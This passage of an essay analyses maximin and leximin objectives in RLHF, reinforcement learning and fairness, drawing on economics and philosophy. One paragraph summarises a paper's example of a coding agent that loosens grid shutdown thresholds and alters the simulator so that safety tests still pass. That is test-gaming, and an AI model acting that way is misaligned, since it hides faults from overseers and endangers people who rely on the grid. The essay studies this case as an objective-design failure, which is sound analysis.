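Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin-RLHF does much worse when the minority is small, because it learns each group's reward model from that group's data alone. If a group supplies 1% of 10,000 comparisons, its reward model has only 100 to learn from. In a repeat of the film review experiment, the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before it came close to parity with the majority.

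Their own method keeps the maximin objective but assumes that groups have some preferences in common. It learns these common features from everyone's data and uses each group's data only to decide how much each feature matters to that group. They tested it on film reviews and on school mathematics problems, where a majority wanted short solutions and a minority wanted detailed ones. Higher scores mean that the minority was better served:

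| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Both methods fall well short of a model trained on the minority's and majority's true rewards, which scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. In mathematics, sharing features helped the minority when it supplied 10% of the data or less, but hurt it when it supplied more. This may be because a group with enough data of its own gains little from the majority's data, which can then make its reward model less accurate.

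Other researchers have softened the minimum. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies worst-group training to a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. One version of its objective mixes the average loss and the worst-group loss:

$$(1-\chi)\times\text{average loss} + \chi\times\text{worst-group loss}$$

At $\chi = 1$ only the worst group counts, and at $\chi = 0$ only the average does. The designer has to choose a value in between, and so decide how much the better-served groups should lose.

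*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) adjusts each group's weight during training according to its past rewards. If $h_g$ is a running average of group $g$'s rewards, its weight is proportional to $e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}$. With two groups at 0.6 and 0.8, the one at 0.6 gets 88% of the weight. When the weights are equal, the formula that combines the weighted rewards scores an answer that one group loves and another dislikes slightly higher than one that both find middling, so only the weights protect the group that is behind.

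Srewa and colleagues trained three models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters to match the survey answers of different countries and American demographic groups. Their method raised the lowest group score by up to 28% compared with averaging. It usually beat the pure minimum rule too, even on the lowest score, which that rule is supposed to maximise. On the country surveys with Gemma-2-2B, their method had an average score of 0.861 and a lowest score of 0.843, and the minimum rule scored lower on both. In one exception, when Llama-3.2-3B had to rank answers for the American groups, the minimum rule gave a slightly higher lowest score (0.294 against 0.285) but a much lower average (0.434 against 0.499).

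The experiments by Chakraborty, Mukherjee, Srewa and their colleagues all used models with at most seven billion parameters and preferences that were mostly simulated. They are not evidence that any frontier developer trains its models this way.

### Rewards that build up over time

Reinforcement learning also trains programs that make a long series of decisions, such as controllers for traffic lights. At a junction, the designer can give each road its own reward and train a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises the lowest reward. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this with a version of the same game. The method alternates between updating the weights on the rewards and updating its estimates of how much reward each action will lead to. In tests on traffic signals, it achieved a higher minimum reward than the methods it was compared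 with.

The usual approach is to fix the weights in advance and maximise the weighted sum. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *FairDICE* that this can't capture max-min fairness. Suppose three policies give two roads scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If the weights sum to 1, one of the first two policies always scores at least 5 and the third scores 4, so a weighted sum never selects the third, although maximin does. Kim and colleagues' method can pursue goals of this kind using only a fixed record of past decisions, which is useful where trial and error would be dangerous.

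As with the shared violin, switching at random between the first two policies would do better still, giving each road 5 on average. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, found that random policies of this kind improved fairness. So did policies that track the rewards each objective has already received, because they can make up for past neglect. Their paper uses a generalised Gini formula, one of the sorted and weighted scores described earlier, instead of a strict minimum.

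### How many groups?

These formulas take the minimum over a list of groups that somebody has to draw up. MaxMin-RLHF used two groups in its experiments. If a designer puts everyone in one group, the objective becomes an ordinary average. If every annotator is a separate group, each reward model has too little data. Any grouping in between hides differences within groups, so a person can be served very badly even though their group does well on average.

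Having more groups also makes the minimum harder to measure. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, studied this in prompt optimisation, where a program searches for better instructions to a model without changing the model itself. They tested 22 optimised prompts on MultiNLI, and 17 were significantly better than the original prompt on the whole test. When they split the same examples at random into ten groups and compared the lowest group scores, none was significantly better. The model's answers were the same, but each group's score was based on only a tenth of the data.

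Taking the best of many attempts adds a bias in the other direction. On a test of recognising toxic comments, the best of 36 prompts raised the lowest group score by 1.9 points. Marchenko and Somov calculated that even if none of the prompts were a real improvement, the best of 36 would gain 2.7 points on average by luck.

Raising the minimum and helping the group that started at the bottom can be different goals. In a test with six languages, the original prompt did worst in Amharic. One new prompt raised accuracy in Amharic by 6.1 points, but German then became the lowest language, so the minimum rose by only 2.4. A second new prompt raised Amharic by 5.5 points and the minimum by 3.4, so it ranks higher under a maximin objective. The improvement in Amharic did not carry over to either of two other language models.

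People also belong to several groups at once. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024 combinations, many of which would contain almost nobody. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues developed algorithms that can maximise the lowest group's reward even when the number of overlapping groups grows exponentially (*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, 2025). This solves the problem of computing time, but not the shortage of data about small groups.

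### Putting groups' rewards on one scale

Applying a worst-off-first rule requires knowing whether one group is worse off than another, and comparisons between answers don't provide that information. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person's choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. So adding 5 to all of one group's rewards leaves every predicted choice the same, but it can change which group has the lowest reward.

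Suppose the reward models for two groups give these scores:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Lowest | Lowest after adding 5 to group 2's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Answer Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Maximin selects Y with the original scores and X with the new ones, although both sets of scores fit the groups' choices equally well. A sum selects X both times, because adding a constant to one group's scores raises every answer's total by the same amount. In this respect, maximin requires more information from preference data than a sum does.

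The spread of the scores causes problems for both rules. If members of a group choose inconsistently, perhaps because they are tired or disagree with one another, the reward model gives all answers similar scores, and the group seems to care little about which answer it gets. Mukherjee and colleagues prove, within their framework, that the group with the lowest reward is the one whose rewards favour particular answers least strongly. But adding a constant to a group's rewards can change which group has the lowest reward without changing how strongly those rewards favour any answer, so the result can hold only if the zero points have already been fixed in some other way.

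Designers have tried several ways round the problem. Srewa and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 1 by how closely it matches a prediction of the group's survey responses. This puts all groups on a common scale, but the scale measures only resemblance, and the remaining mismatch may affect two groups with scores of 0.8 very differently. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) finds a related structural limitation in a popular training method that normalises rewards within a set of sampled answers. The limitation arises when users' rewards follow different distributions, and the paper proposes a modified version of the method.

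In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) avoid comparing the groups' reward levels during training. Their method varies its answers according to the groups each user belongs to. It looks for a single policy that no group's members would, on average, reject in favour of any fixed mixture of answers. This requires only comparisons within each group, and the groups may overlap.

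They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. For each group, they divided the average rating under the best fixed mixture by the average rating the group actually got, so 1 means the group did as well as it would have with that mixture, and higher ratios are worse. The worst-served group had a ratio of 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with a standard method that trains on the whole population and serves everyone the same mixture. Choosing among the coffees at random gave 1.12, so the worst-served group did better under random choice than under the standard method.

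The method requires the user's groups as an input for each answer, so it can't help where everyone must receive the same answer, as with a public notice. It also gives no priority to a group whose best available option is poor. Such a group can have a ratio of 1 and still be much worse off than the others.

### What the drift penalty protects

Developers include the drift penalty in RLHF to keep what the original model does well and to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. In MaxMin-RLHF the penalty is the same for every group, so it doesn't change which group counts as worst off, though it still affects how much the model can do for that group.

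For a single reward $r$, the best model under the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the original model gives a detailed answer 99% of the time and a concise one 1% of the time, and the worst-off group's reward is one point higher for the concise answer. If the model trains on that group's reward alone with a penalty weight $\beta$ of 1, it will give the concise answer 2.7% of the time. At $\beta = 0.2$ this rises to 60%, and at $\beta = 0.1$ to 99.6%. With a large penalty, the adversary can put all its weight on the worst-off group and still barely raise that group's reward.

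The penalty therefore also preserves the original model's tendencies. If that model learned mostly from text that suits the majority, the answers a minority wants will start out rare, and moving towards them will incur a large penalty. Because only the ratio $r/\beta$ appears in the formula, multiplying a group's rewards by ten has the same effect on this model as cutting the penalty to a tenth.

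Brodkey and colleagues use a fixed limit on drift instead of a penalty. They apply it both to the answers a group receives and to the best mixture used for comparison, so a group's ratio can be 1 even if its favourite answers lie beyond the limit and it never gets them.

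## Harming people above the floor

Even with accurate figures and honest reports, a worst-off-first objective can lead a machine to harm people who aren't worst off. Under maximin, taking away everything they have above the floor doesn't change the score. Leximin counts that loss, but it allows any loss above the floor in return for even a tiny gain at the bottom, as long as everyone ends up above the old floor.

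### When the machine has a second aim

Option A gave Ana, Ben, Cai, Dee and Eli (10, 40, 50, 60, 80), and option B gave each of them 10. Maximin scores both at 10, so a machine with no other aim could pick either. Most real systems do have another aim, such as saving money or electricity, and designers often include it as a small penalty. Suppose each point of well-being costs one unit of a budget, and the machine maximises the floor minus a thousandth of what it spends:

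$$\text{A: } 10 - \frac{240}{1000} = 9.76 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 10 - \frac{50}{1000} = 9.95$$

The machine chooses B. It would still do so if the penalty were a millionth, because the 190 points that the other four people have above the floor add nothing to A's score. The designer may have meant the penalty to discourage waste, but with this objective it also discourages letting people have anything above the floor.

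The drift penalty in MaxMin-RLHF also acts as a second objective. If several models serve the worst-off group equally well, the penalty favours the one closest to the original model, whether or not that model suits the other groups.

### Objectives that leave something out

Similar trouble arises with any objective that omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a program that ranks posts for a website. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Community well-being is very hard to measure, so they tell the program to maximise only revenue and engagement. In a simulation, overall value rose at first, then levelled off and fell quickly as the program further reduced diversity and well-being. Overall value eventually fell in the same way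 when the program maximised any other pair of attributes.

Their general model makes these assumptions:

- A person values several attributes of the world, and is better off whenever any of them rises.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum.
- The machine's objective includes only some of the attributes. It rises whenever any of those rises, and the machine pushes it as high as it can go.

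If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could lower one a little further and use the freed resources to raise something in its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this alone need not be bad, since the minimum may be tolerable. Their main theorem shows that the person's utility will end up below any given level if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable (formally, the feasible states above any given level of utility must form a compact set). Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

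Maximin doesn't quite fit this model. If we treat each person's level as an attribute, the objective includes all five people, but it doesn't rise when Eli goes from 80 to 90, and the theorem requires it to. The objective in effect omits Eli's 70 points above the floor. Eli's level does count once it reaches the floor, so the machine has no reason to push it any lower. Unlike a sum, maximin therefore limits how far anyone can fall, but the limit gives little protection if the floor is very low.

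The soft minimum described earlier does fit, because it rises whenever anyone's level rises. Suppose the levels measure only income, and protecting people's privacy uses resources that could raise incomes. If a machine that maximises the soft minimum settles on a final state, everyone's privacy will be as low as it can be.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make its objective safe. They study objectives that, like maximin, score only outcomes and not how the agent brought them about. In their example, a coding agent manages software for an electricity grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and then alters the simulator so that the tests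 still pass. The designers could correct this fault, but there are too many possible faults to list in advance.

Their theorem gives a minimum number of bits of information about the designer's wishes:

$$\text{bits} \ge \frac{1}{p}\left(v\log_2\frac{v}{w} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-w}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the lowest acceptable value, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and $w$ is roughly the value to expect from a capable agent with an arbitrary goal. The term $p$ is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If $v$ is 0.5, $w$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or about 300 kilobytes, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues get millions or billions of terabytes because they suppose safe outcomes are so rare that identifying even one might take terabytes.

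They also assume that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of others, except perhaps very similar ones. This assumption fits worst-off-first rules poorly, because a designer who tells a machine that Pareto improvements are good settles an enormous number of comparisons at once. The theorem is a reason to be careful about giving powerful agents fixed objectives, but it doesn't show that a maximin objective leads to catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues also prove that if the designer limits how far the agent can stray from a harmless starting policy, even a little information can be enough to improve on that policy.

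### From A to C in five steps

Leximin ranks A above B. But it also ranks C, where everyone has 11, above A, although Ana gains only one point and the other four lose 186 between them. A condition named after the economist Peter Hammond shows why it is difficult to give priority to the worse-off and still refuse such an extreme trade.

Suppose two outcomes, $x$ and $y$, differ for only two people, $i$ and $j$, and

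$$y_j > x_j > x_i > y_i$$

Hammond equity applies when person $i$ is worse off than person $j$ in both outcomes $x$ and $y$, but $i$ does better in $x$ than in $y$, while $j$ does better in $y$. It requires us to rank $x$ at least as high as $y$. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) compares this with a strict version, under which $x$ must rank higher, and with the older Pigou–Dalton principle, which applies only if $i$ gains exactly as much as $j$ loses. Under Hammond equity, $j$'s loss can be any size relative to $i$'s gain.

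Applying it four times takes us most of the way from A to C:

| Step | Ana | Ben | Cai | Dee | Eli | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 240 |
| Ana gains 0.2, Ben loses 29 | 10.2 | 11 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 211.2 |
| Ana gains 0.2, Cai loses 39 | 10.4 | 11 | 11 | 60 | 80 | 172.4 |
| Ana gains 0.2, Dee loses 49 | 10.6 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 80 | 123.6 |
| Ana gains 0.2, Eli loses 69 | 10.8 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 54.8 |
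| Ana gains 0.2 (option C) | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 55 |

In each of the first four steps, Ana gains and one better-off person loses but stays above her, so Hammond equity ranks the new outcome at least as high as the one before. The last step is a Pareto improvement. If our ranking is transitive, C must be better than A.

Anyone who thinks A is better has to reject one of the steps. The first is already hard to accept, because Ben loses 29 points so that Ana can gain 0.2. Even if Ana gained only 0.0002 points in each step, the same argument would rank A below an outcome in which everyone has 10.001.

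### Why these conditions lead to leximin

D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, state the general result, whose proof they credit to an earlier paper by Hammond. Suppose we want a method of ranking outcomes that works for any levels people might have and meets four conditions:

- The ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's levels in those two outcomes.
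- A Pareto improvement always ranks higher.
- It doesn't matter which person is at which level.
- The strict version of Hammond equity holds.

Leximin is the only method that meets all four, and the five steps show why. For any two sorted lists that differ, we can start from the one with the lower level at the first difference. We raise that level in tiny steps, and with each step we bring one higher person down to just below the level at the same place in the other list. Once nobody from the first difference upwards is better off than in the other list, a Pareto improvement completes the move to that list.

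A second theorem by d'Aspremont and Gevers shows that we can't avoid leximin just by giving up Hammond equity if we can compare people's levels but not the sizes of their gains and losses. The theorem keeps the first three conditions and adds that people whom a choice doesn't affect should have no influence on it. Only two kinds of ranking are then left, leximin and its mirror image, leximax, which always sides with the better-off person. If we reject leximax, we have to accept leximin.

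This is because, if we can't compare the sizes of gains and losses, a ranking has to stay the same when we stretch or squeeze the scale. In the first step, Ana goes from 10 to 10.2 and Ben from 40 to 11. We could relabel 10, 10.2, 11 and 40 as 0, 97, 98 and 99, which keeps the levels in the same order. Ana then gains 97 points and Ben loses one. Both scales contain the same information about who is better off than whom, so a rule that uses only this information can't approve the step on one scale and reject it on the other.

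If we can compare gains and losses but not levels, the same first three conditions lead to adding up everyone's utility. D'Aspremont and Gevers suspected that the choice between leximin and utilitarianism was artificial, because they thought that once we can compare people at all, it is natural to compare both their levels and their gains. Many machines have data that allow both comparisons, such as error rates or hours of tutoring, so a designer who uses leximin often has information about the size of a loss and has decided to ignore it.

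Leximin can also let one person's interest override those of any number of better-off people. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, showed that, under broad conditions, a society that follows leximin whenever a choice affects only two people must follow it in every choice. The economist Amartya Sen found this extension from two people to many the least acceptable part of the theory. In *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976), he argued that siding with the worse-off of two people may be reasonable if we know nothing about the size of the gains and losses, but that it is much harder to accept one person's interest prevailing in a community of a billion where everyone else has the opposite interest. In Sen's proof, the problem comes from the assumption that people whom a choice doesn't affect have no influence on it. The assumption lets one person override everyone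 else through a series of steps, even though it looks harmless in each one.

Sen did not conclude that utilitarianism was right. He thought it was still open to the criticism that it can favor the better-off person even when only two people are involved.

### When the floor barely moves

In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1973) described medical treatments that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at a cost that would reduce the rest of the population to poverty. Maximin appears to require a society to provide them.

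A small model shows how one person can absorb nearly everything. Start from option A, and suppose a machine can take points from the other four people and spend them on treating Ana. If it spends $s$ points, her level becomes

$$10 + \frac{s}{s + 100}$$

The first ten points raise Ana's level by 0.09, and each further ten raise it by less. Her level can never reach 11, but every extra point raises it a little, so under both maximin and leximin the machine keeps spending points until the others have fallen to her level and all five people are at about 10.65. By then it has spent 187 points to raise Ana by 0.65, and the last ten raised her by about 0.01.

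If the treatment has no effect, Ana stays at 10 whatever the machine does. Every option that keeps the others at 10 or above then ties under maximin, so maximin doesn't protect them from losses down to 10. Leximin handles this case well. It compares Ben's outcome next, so the machine takes nothing from the others to treat Ana. But if the treatment would help her by even a ten-thousandth of a point, the machine may take almost everything from them under leximin. Any real estimate of a treatment's effect has an error much larger than that.

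Something similar can happen when engineers train a model with group DRO, the method that shifts weight to the group with the highest loss. Suppose one group's examples are so noisy that no model can get the group's loss below 1.0, while another group has a loss of 0.4. If the two groups start with equal weights and the step size is 0.5, as before, the noisy group's weight will be about 400 times the other's after 20 updates each. Training then focuses almost entirely on a group it can't help. The other group's loss can rise to 1.0 before that group regains much weight.

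Harsanyi used similar cases against Rawls. In one, a society has spare resources that it can't divide. It can teach higher mathematics to an exceptionally gifted person who longs to learn it, or train a severely disabled person who might learn to tie their shoelaces. The difference principle favours training the disabled person. In another, a very expensive treatment would slightly improve a disabled person's condition, but paying for it would mean denying higher education to some of the most gifted people. The difference principle would require the treatment no matter how many people were denied higher education.

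According to Harsanyi, Rawls accepted such consequences because he thought we should treat people as ends in themselves, never merely as means to a higher total. Harsanyi replied that refusing someone a resource they have no prior claim to is different from using that person for others' benefit. He added that if refusing to meet someone's small need does treat them as a mere means, refusing to meet a great need for the sake of a small one must do so even more.

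### Levelling down in machine learning

Levelling down makes better-off people worse off without making anyone better off, as in the move from A to B. It is easy to do with a predictive model. Suppose a model that gives yes-or-no answers is wrong for 10% of people in one group and 20% in another. If its developer randomly reverses one in eight of its answers for the first group, that group's error rate rises to 20%, which makes the two groups equal without helping anyone.

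Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many common fairness methods harm the better-served group. These methods aim to reduce the gap between groups, which they can do by making predictions worse for that group. The criticism applies less to worst-off-first rules. An objective that minimises the gap prefers error rates of 20% for both groups to rates of 10% and 20%, while maximin ranks the two models equally and leximin prefers the one with rates of 10% and 20%.

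In the experiments described earlier, the fall in the average varied a great deal relative to the worst-off group's gain. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs far more than it lowered the average, and few people would object to that trade. In one of Srewa and colleagues' tests, however, switching from their softer method to the strict minimum rule lowered the average score about seven times as much as it raised the lowest. Neither trade is nearly as extreme as the one between A and C, but a developer who looks only at the worst group's score would miss the difference between these two results.

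### A worst-off-first rule for car crashes

A self-driving car may face an emergency in which every action puts somebody at risk. *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Leben, 2017) proposed that the car estimate each person's chance of survival under each possible action and then apply maximin. Leben argues that self-interested people would agree to this rule if they bargained from a fair original position. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2017) discussed the proposal using a car that can either swerve or slow down, and called it "eminently feasible". It also mentioned a "Randian" alternative that would put the driver's interests above those of pedestrians.

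The proposal faces the same difficulty as option C. Suppose five people are at risk, and the car estimates these chances of survival:

| Action | Lowest chance | Each of the other four | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 10% | 95% | 3.9 |
| Swerve | 11% | 11% | 0.55 |

Under maximin, the car would swerve, raising one person's chance of survival by one percentage point and causing more than three additional deaths on average. The car would have to estimate the chances of survival in a fraction of a second, and an error of two percentage points in the lowest estimate could reverse the decision. If one of the five were certain to die whatever the car did, maximin would rank all the actions equally, and the car would need another rule to protect the other four.

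Keeling (2018), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that we have reason to reject Leben's answer. Rawls's own conditions for using maximin also count against it. Rawls thought the rule reasonable when people can't judge the odds, but Leben's car has to estimate them before it can apply the rule. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five people would have a 78% chance of survival if the car slowed down and 11% if it swerved, so it's hard to see why a self-interested person would agree to swerving.

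Leben continued to defend maximin for machines in *Ethics for Robots* (2019), which compares it with utilitarian and libertarian rules and argues that rival principles can often produce non-cooperative results. That could be a good reason for people who need to cooperate to prefer maximin as a general rule. But slowing down in the example doesn't exploit anyone or give anyone a reason to stop cooperating, so the argument doesn't justify making the car swerve.

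Leben could still say that emergencies rarely look like this. In many of them, the action that gives the most endangered person the best chance may also save the most people. How often these two aims conflict depends on the speeds, the positions of the people and how well the car can brake.

### When people's fortunes are linked

Rawls defended the difference principle in a similar way. He expected the gains of the better-off to help the worst-off in a just society, so huge losses to the better-off for tiny gains to the worst-off would not arise in practice. Arrow thought this was plainly false as a description of economic policy. A government can help the rich and hurt the poor by cutting both income tax for the highest earners and welfare payments. Fair access to jobs would not remove the conflict, because people would still differ in their biological and cultural inheritance and in their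 luck.

Arrow also saw a dilemma in the defence. If everyone's satisfaction rose and fall together, maximin and the sum of utilities would select the same policies, so there would be no practical reason to choose between them. This is convincing against the strong claim that everyone always gains together, but a weaker claim could still help Rawls. If people's fortunes are linked closely enough to prevent the most extreme trades but some conflicts remain, the two rules will sometimes select different policies, and maximin's choices may still be reasonable.

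Rawls also warned against relying too much on counterexamples, since every theory is probably wrong somewhere and we should look for the best approximation overall. Harsanyi agreed that the difference principle and utilitarianism would recommend much the same thing in most everyday situations. But he said that we have to look at the cases where they disagree to decide between them, and that a counterexample to a theory's most basic principle is more serious than one to a detail.

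Even if bad cases are rare, a machine may be more likely than a legislature to find one because it can search far more options. Suppose one option in 10,000 helps the worst-off person slightly but greatly harms everyone else. A legislature that considers five proposals has about a 0.05% chance of encountering such an option. A program that searches a million options will find about 100 of them, and it will choose one if that option has the highest floor.

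## Raising the recorded floor without helping the worst-off

The recorded floor can rise without any change in the real one if people leave the data, the designer groups them differently, the data cover a different period or decision, or the scale misses something. Any of these can happen even if everyone reports truthfully.

### When the worst-off drop out

Under option A (10, 40, 50, 60, 80), a program that counts only the people still in its records raises the recorded minimum by 30 points if Ana leaves the data, but by only one point if it raises her from 10 to 11.

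People often quit software that serves them badly. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models a service that loses users this way. In each round, some users quit, newcomers arrive, and the developer retrains the model on the current users. In one version, a user's chance of quitting equals the model's error rate for their group.

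Suppose two groups each gain 1,000 users a round and lose a share of their users equal to their error rates, which stay at 10% and 40%. Departures match arrivals once the first group has 10,000 users and the second has 2,500. If the developer publishes accuracy only for groups of at least 3,000, to avoid noisy figures, the recorded floor is 90%, although the second group still gets 60% accuracy.

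In practice the error rates would also change, because a model trained on less data from a group tends to make more errors for that group. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups that began with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Under ordinary training, one group gained a slight lead by chance, the model began to favour it, and after 500 rounds the other group had almost disappeared from the data.

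They then tried a form of worst-case training that doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\ell - \eta,\, 0)^2\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on an example and $\eta$ is a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an example with a loss of 0.4 counts for nothing, while one with a loss of 1.0 counts 25 times as much as one with a loss of 0.6. A badly served group has many high losses, so it gets most of the weight. In the simulation, accuracy for the group that would otherwise have shrunk stayed at about 80%.

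Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method on a program that suggests the next word as people type. Online workers used it to retype tweets in African-American English or Standard American English, and 1,000 of them rated it. Worst-case training raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who said they would keep using the program from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the majority dialect. The researchers projected long-run user numbers from these answers and did not observe anyone leaving a real service.

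This is some evidence that a worst-off-first objective can reduce attrition if it starts early enough. Once a group has almost vanished from the data, no training method can protect it. The objective also has trouble with noisy or malicious examples, because they have high losses too and can easily resemble a neglected minority.

### Comparing populations of different sizes

Some decisions change who exists or who lives in a place, so the lists really do differ in length. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson studied how to extend leximin to such cases. If we just compare the lists from the bottom up, a world with four people at 40, 50, 60 and 80 ranks above a world with the same four people plus Ana at 10.

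One of their extensions sets a critical level and adds imaginary people at that level to the shorter list until the lengths match. Ordinary leximin then compares the two lists. With a critical level of 5, the list without Ana becomes (5, 40, 50, 60, 80) and ranks below the list with her. With a critical level of 20, it becomes (20, 40, 50, 60, 80) and ranks above the list with her.

A low critical level therefore removes the reward for having fewer badly-off people, but it can reward having more of them. At a critical level of 5, for example, leximin prefers six people at 6 to five people at 100, a result few people would accept. The comparison adds a 5 to the shorter list, making it (5, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100), so its lowest level is below 6.

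The critical level applies to people who would not exist in one of the outcomes. If Ana has stopped using a service, she still has her own level, so the correct list still has five entries.

### Who counts as least advantaged

Rawls left some people out of the comparison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he stressed in his later work that the least advantaged are "fully cooperating" members of society, who do their share of the work and whose physical needs and mental capacities fall within the normal range. His reason was that the difference principle divides what people produce together.

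The philosophers Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen criticised the way this treats people with serious disabilities. Kittay argued that everyone depends on care for part of their life, and that a theory about independent workers leaves out both people who need care and those who provide it. Nussbaum traced the problem to the idea of a contract among people of roughly equal abilities, which makes everyone else an afterthought. Sen objected to the measure, because the same income does less for a person who must spend much of it coping with a disability.

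Rawls agreed that it would be unfair to use the same index of primary goods for people with serious disabilities. He assigned their care to other principles, including fair equality of opportunity, which requires health care, and principles of assistance that he did not spell out.

A designer who copies the restriction without those other principles leaves such people unprotected. Suppose Ana is permanently unable to work, so the objective covers only the other four people in option A. The recorded floor is then Ben's 40, and a policy that raises Ben to 41 and lowers Ana from 10 to 5 counts as an improvement.

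Counting everybody also causes problems. Suppose an insurance scheme charges a premium of 10 and covers losses of 100. The insurer will wrongly refuse some valid claims, leaving those customers 110 worse off, compared with 100 if the scheme did not exist. If they count as the worst-off, maximin favours abolishing the scheme. Leaving them out avoids this result, but then the objective no longer gives the insurer a reason to refuse fewer valid claims.

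### Groups that are too broad or too small

A group's average doesn't show how badly off its worst-off members are, so redrawing the groups can raise the recorded floor. If Ana and Ben form one group under option A and the other three people form another, the averages are 25 and 63, and the recorded floor is 25. If Ana is grouped with Eli instead, the averages are 45 and 50, and the floor rises by 20 points although nobody's life has changed. A machine can then raise the floor to 50 by giving Eli 15 points and taking five from Ana, who falls to 5.

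*Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) points out that Rawls gave priority to the total or average benefits of a group that includes more than the very worst-off individuals, although most readers take him to mean leximin. The paper finds that several plausible definitions of this group lead back to something close to leximin if circular rankings are ruled out, but that defining the group as everyone below some level still allows significant averaging.

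A careless program could game that definition too. With a cutoff of 45, the group under option A is Ana and Ben, and their average is 25. Pushing Cai down from 50 to 44 adds Cai to the group and raises the group's average to about 31. Comparing the same people before and after would prevent this, but the program would then have to track individuals.

Very small groups cause the opposite problem, because which one comes last depends on chance. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time for each of 20 groups, and the developer tests it on 25 examples from each. The lowest group will score about 64% on average. With 400 examples per group, the lowest score will average about 76%, so the recorded floor rises by about 12 points just because the developer collected more data.

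Retesting can create a more tempting illusion of improvement. If the developer gives the lowest-scoring group a treatment that does nothing and then retests it, the group's score will probably return to around 80%, and the treatment will appear to have raised it by 16 points. Marchenko and Somov's experiment with random groups, described earlier, shows how easily the same kind of noise can hide real improvements.

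### Today's users and tomorrow's promises

Rawls allowed inequalities that benefit the worst-off, and a developer can always say the benefit will come later. Speech recognition usually works best for the people companies expect to adopt it first. One company built a Danish system using recordings of people aged 20 to 30 from the largest cities. It worked well for young city dwellers and very badly for other people. Critics of Rawlsian fairness in language technology call this practice subgroup test ballooning.

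Suppose a speech recogniser is right 70% of the time for young speakers and 60% for older ones. If the company develops it for everyone, both groups will reach 75% in two years. If the company starts with young speakers and then adapts the system for older ones, it forecasts 90% for the young and 80% for older speakers. Maximin prefers the second plan, because 80 is more than 75. But if the company never adapts the system, older speakers stay at 60%, while the forecast used to choose the plan still shows a floor of 80%.

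The critics doubt that such forecasts usually come true. Languages and users' needs differ, and smaller markets bring in less revenue, so the adaptation is often slow or never finished. Researchers who work on English often write that they plan to extend their methods to other languages, but many don't follow through. By the time a system reaches the worst-served groups, the company may have started building the next one for the best-served groups.

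The same critics object to snapshot-representative evaluation, which tests a system on a representative sample of its current users. Those users are mostly people for whom the system already works. If the only older people still using the recogniser are those whose speech it handles well, it might score 85% for older users but 60% for older people in general. A developer who maximises the lowest score in this sample could believe that the recogniser no longer works poorly for older people.

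They conclude that designers should care more about gaps between groups than about the level of the lowest one, and they give three arguments:

- Technology improves quickly, so a gain in the lowest score may soon matter little. A gap can last, because badly served people leave and supply less data.
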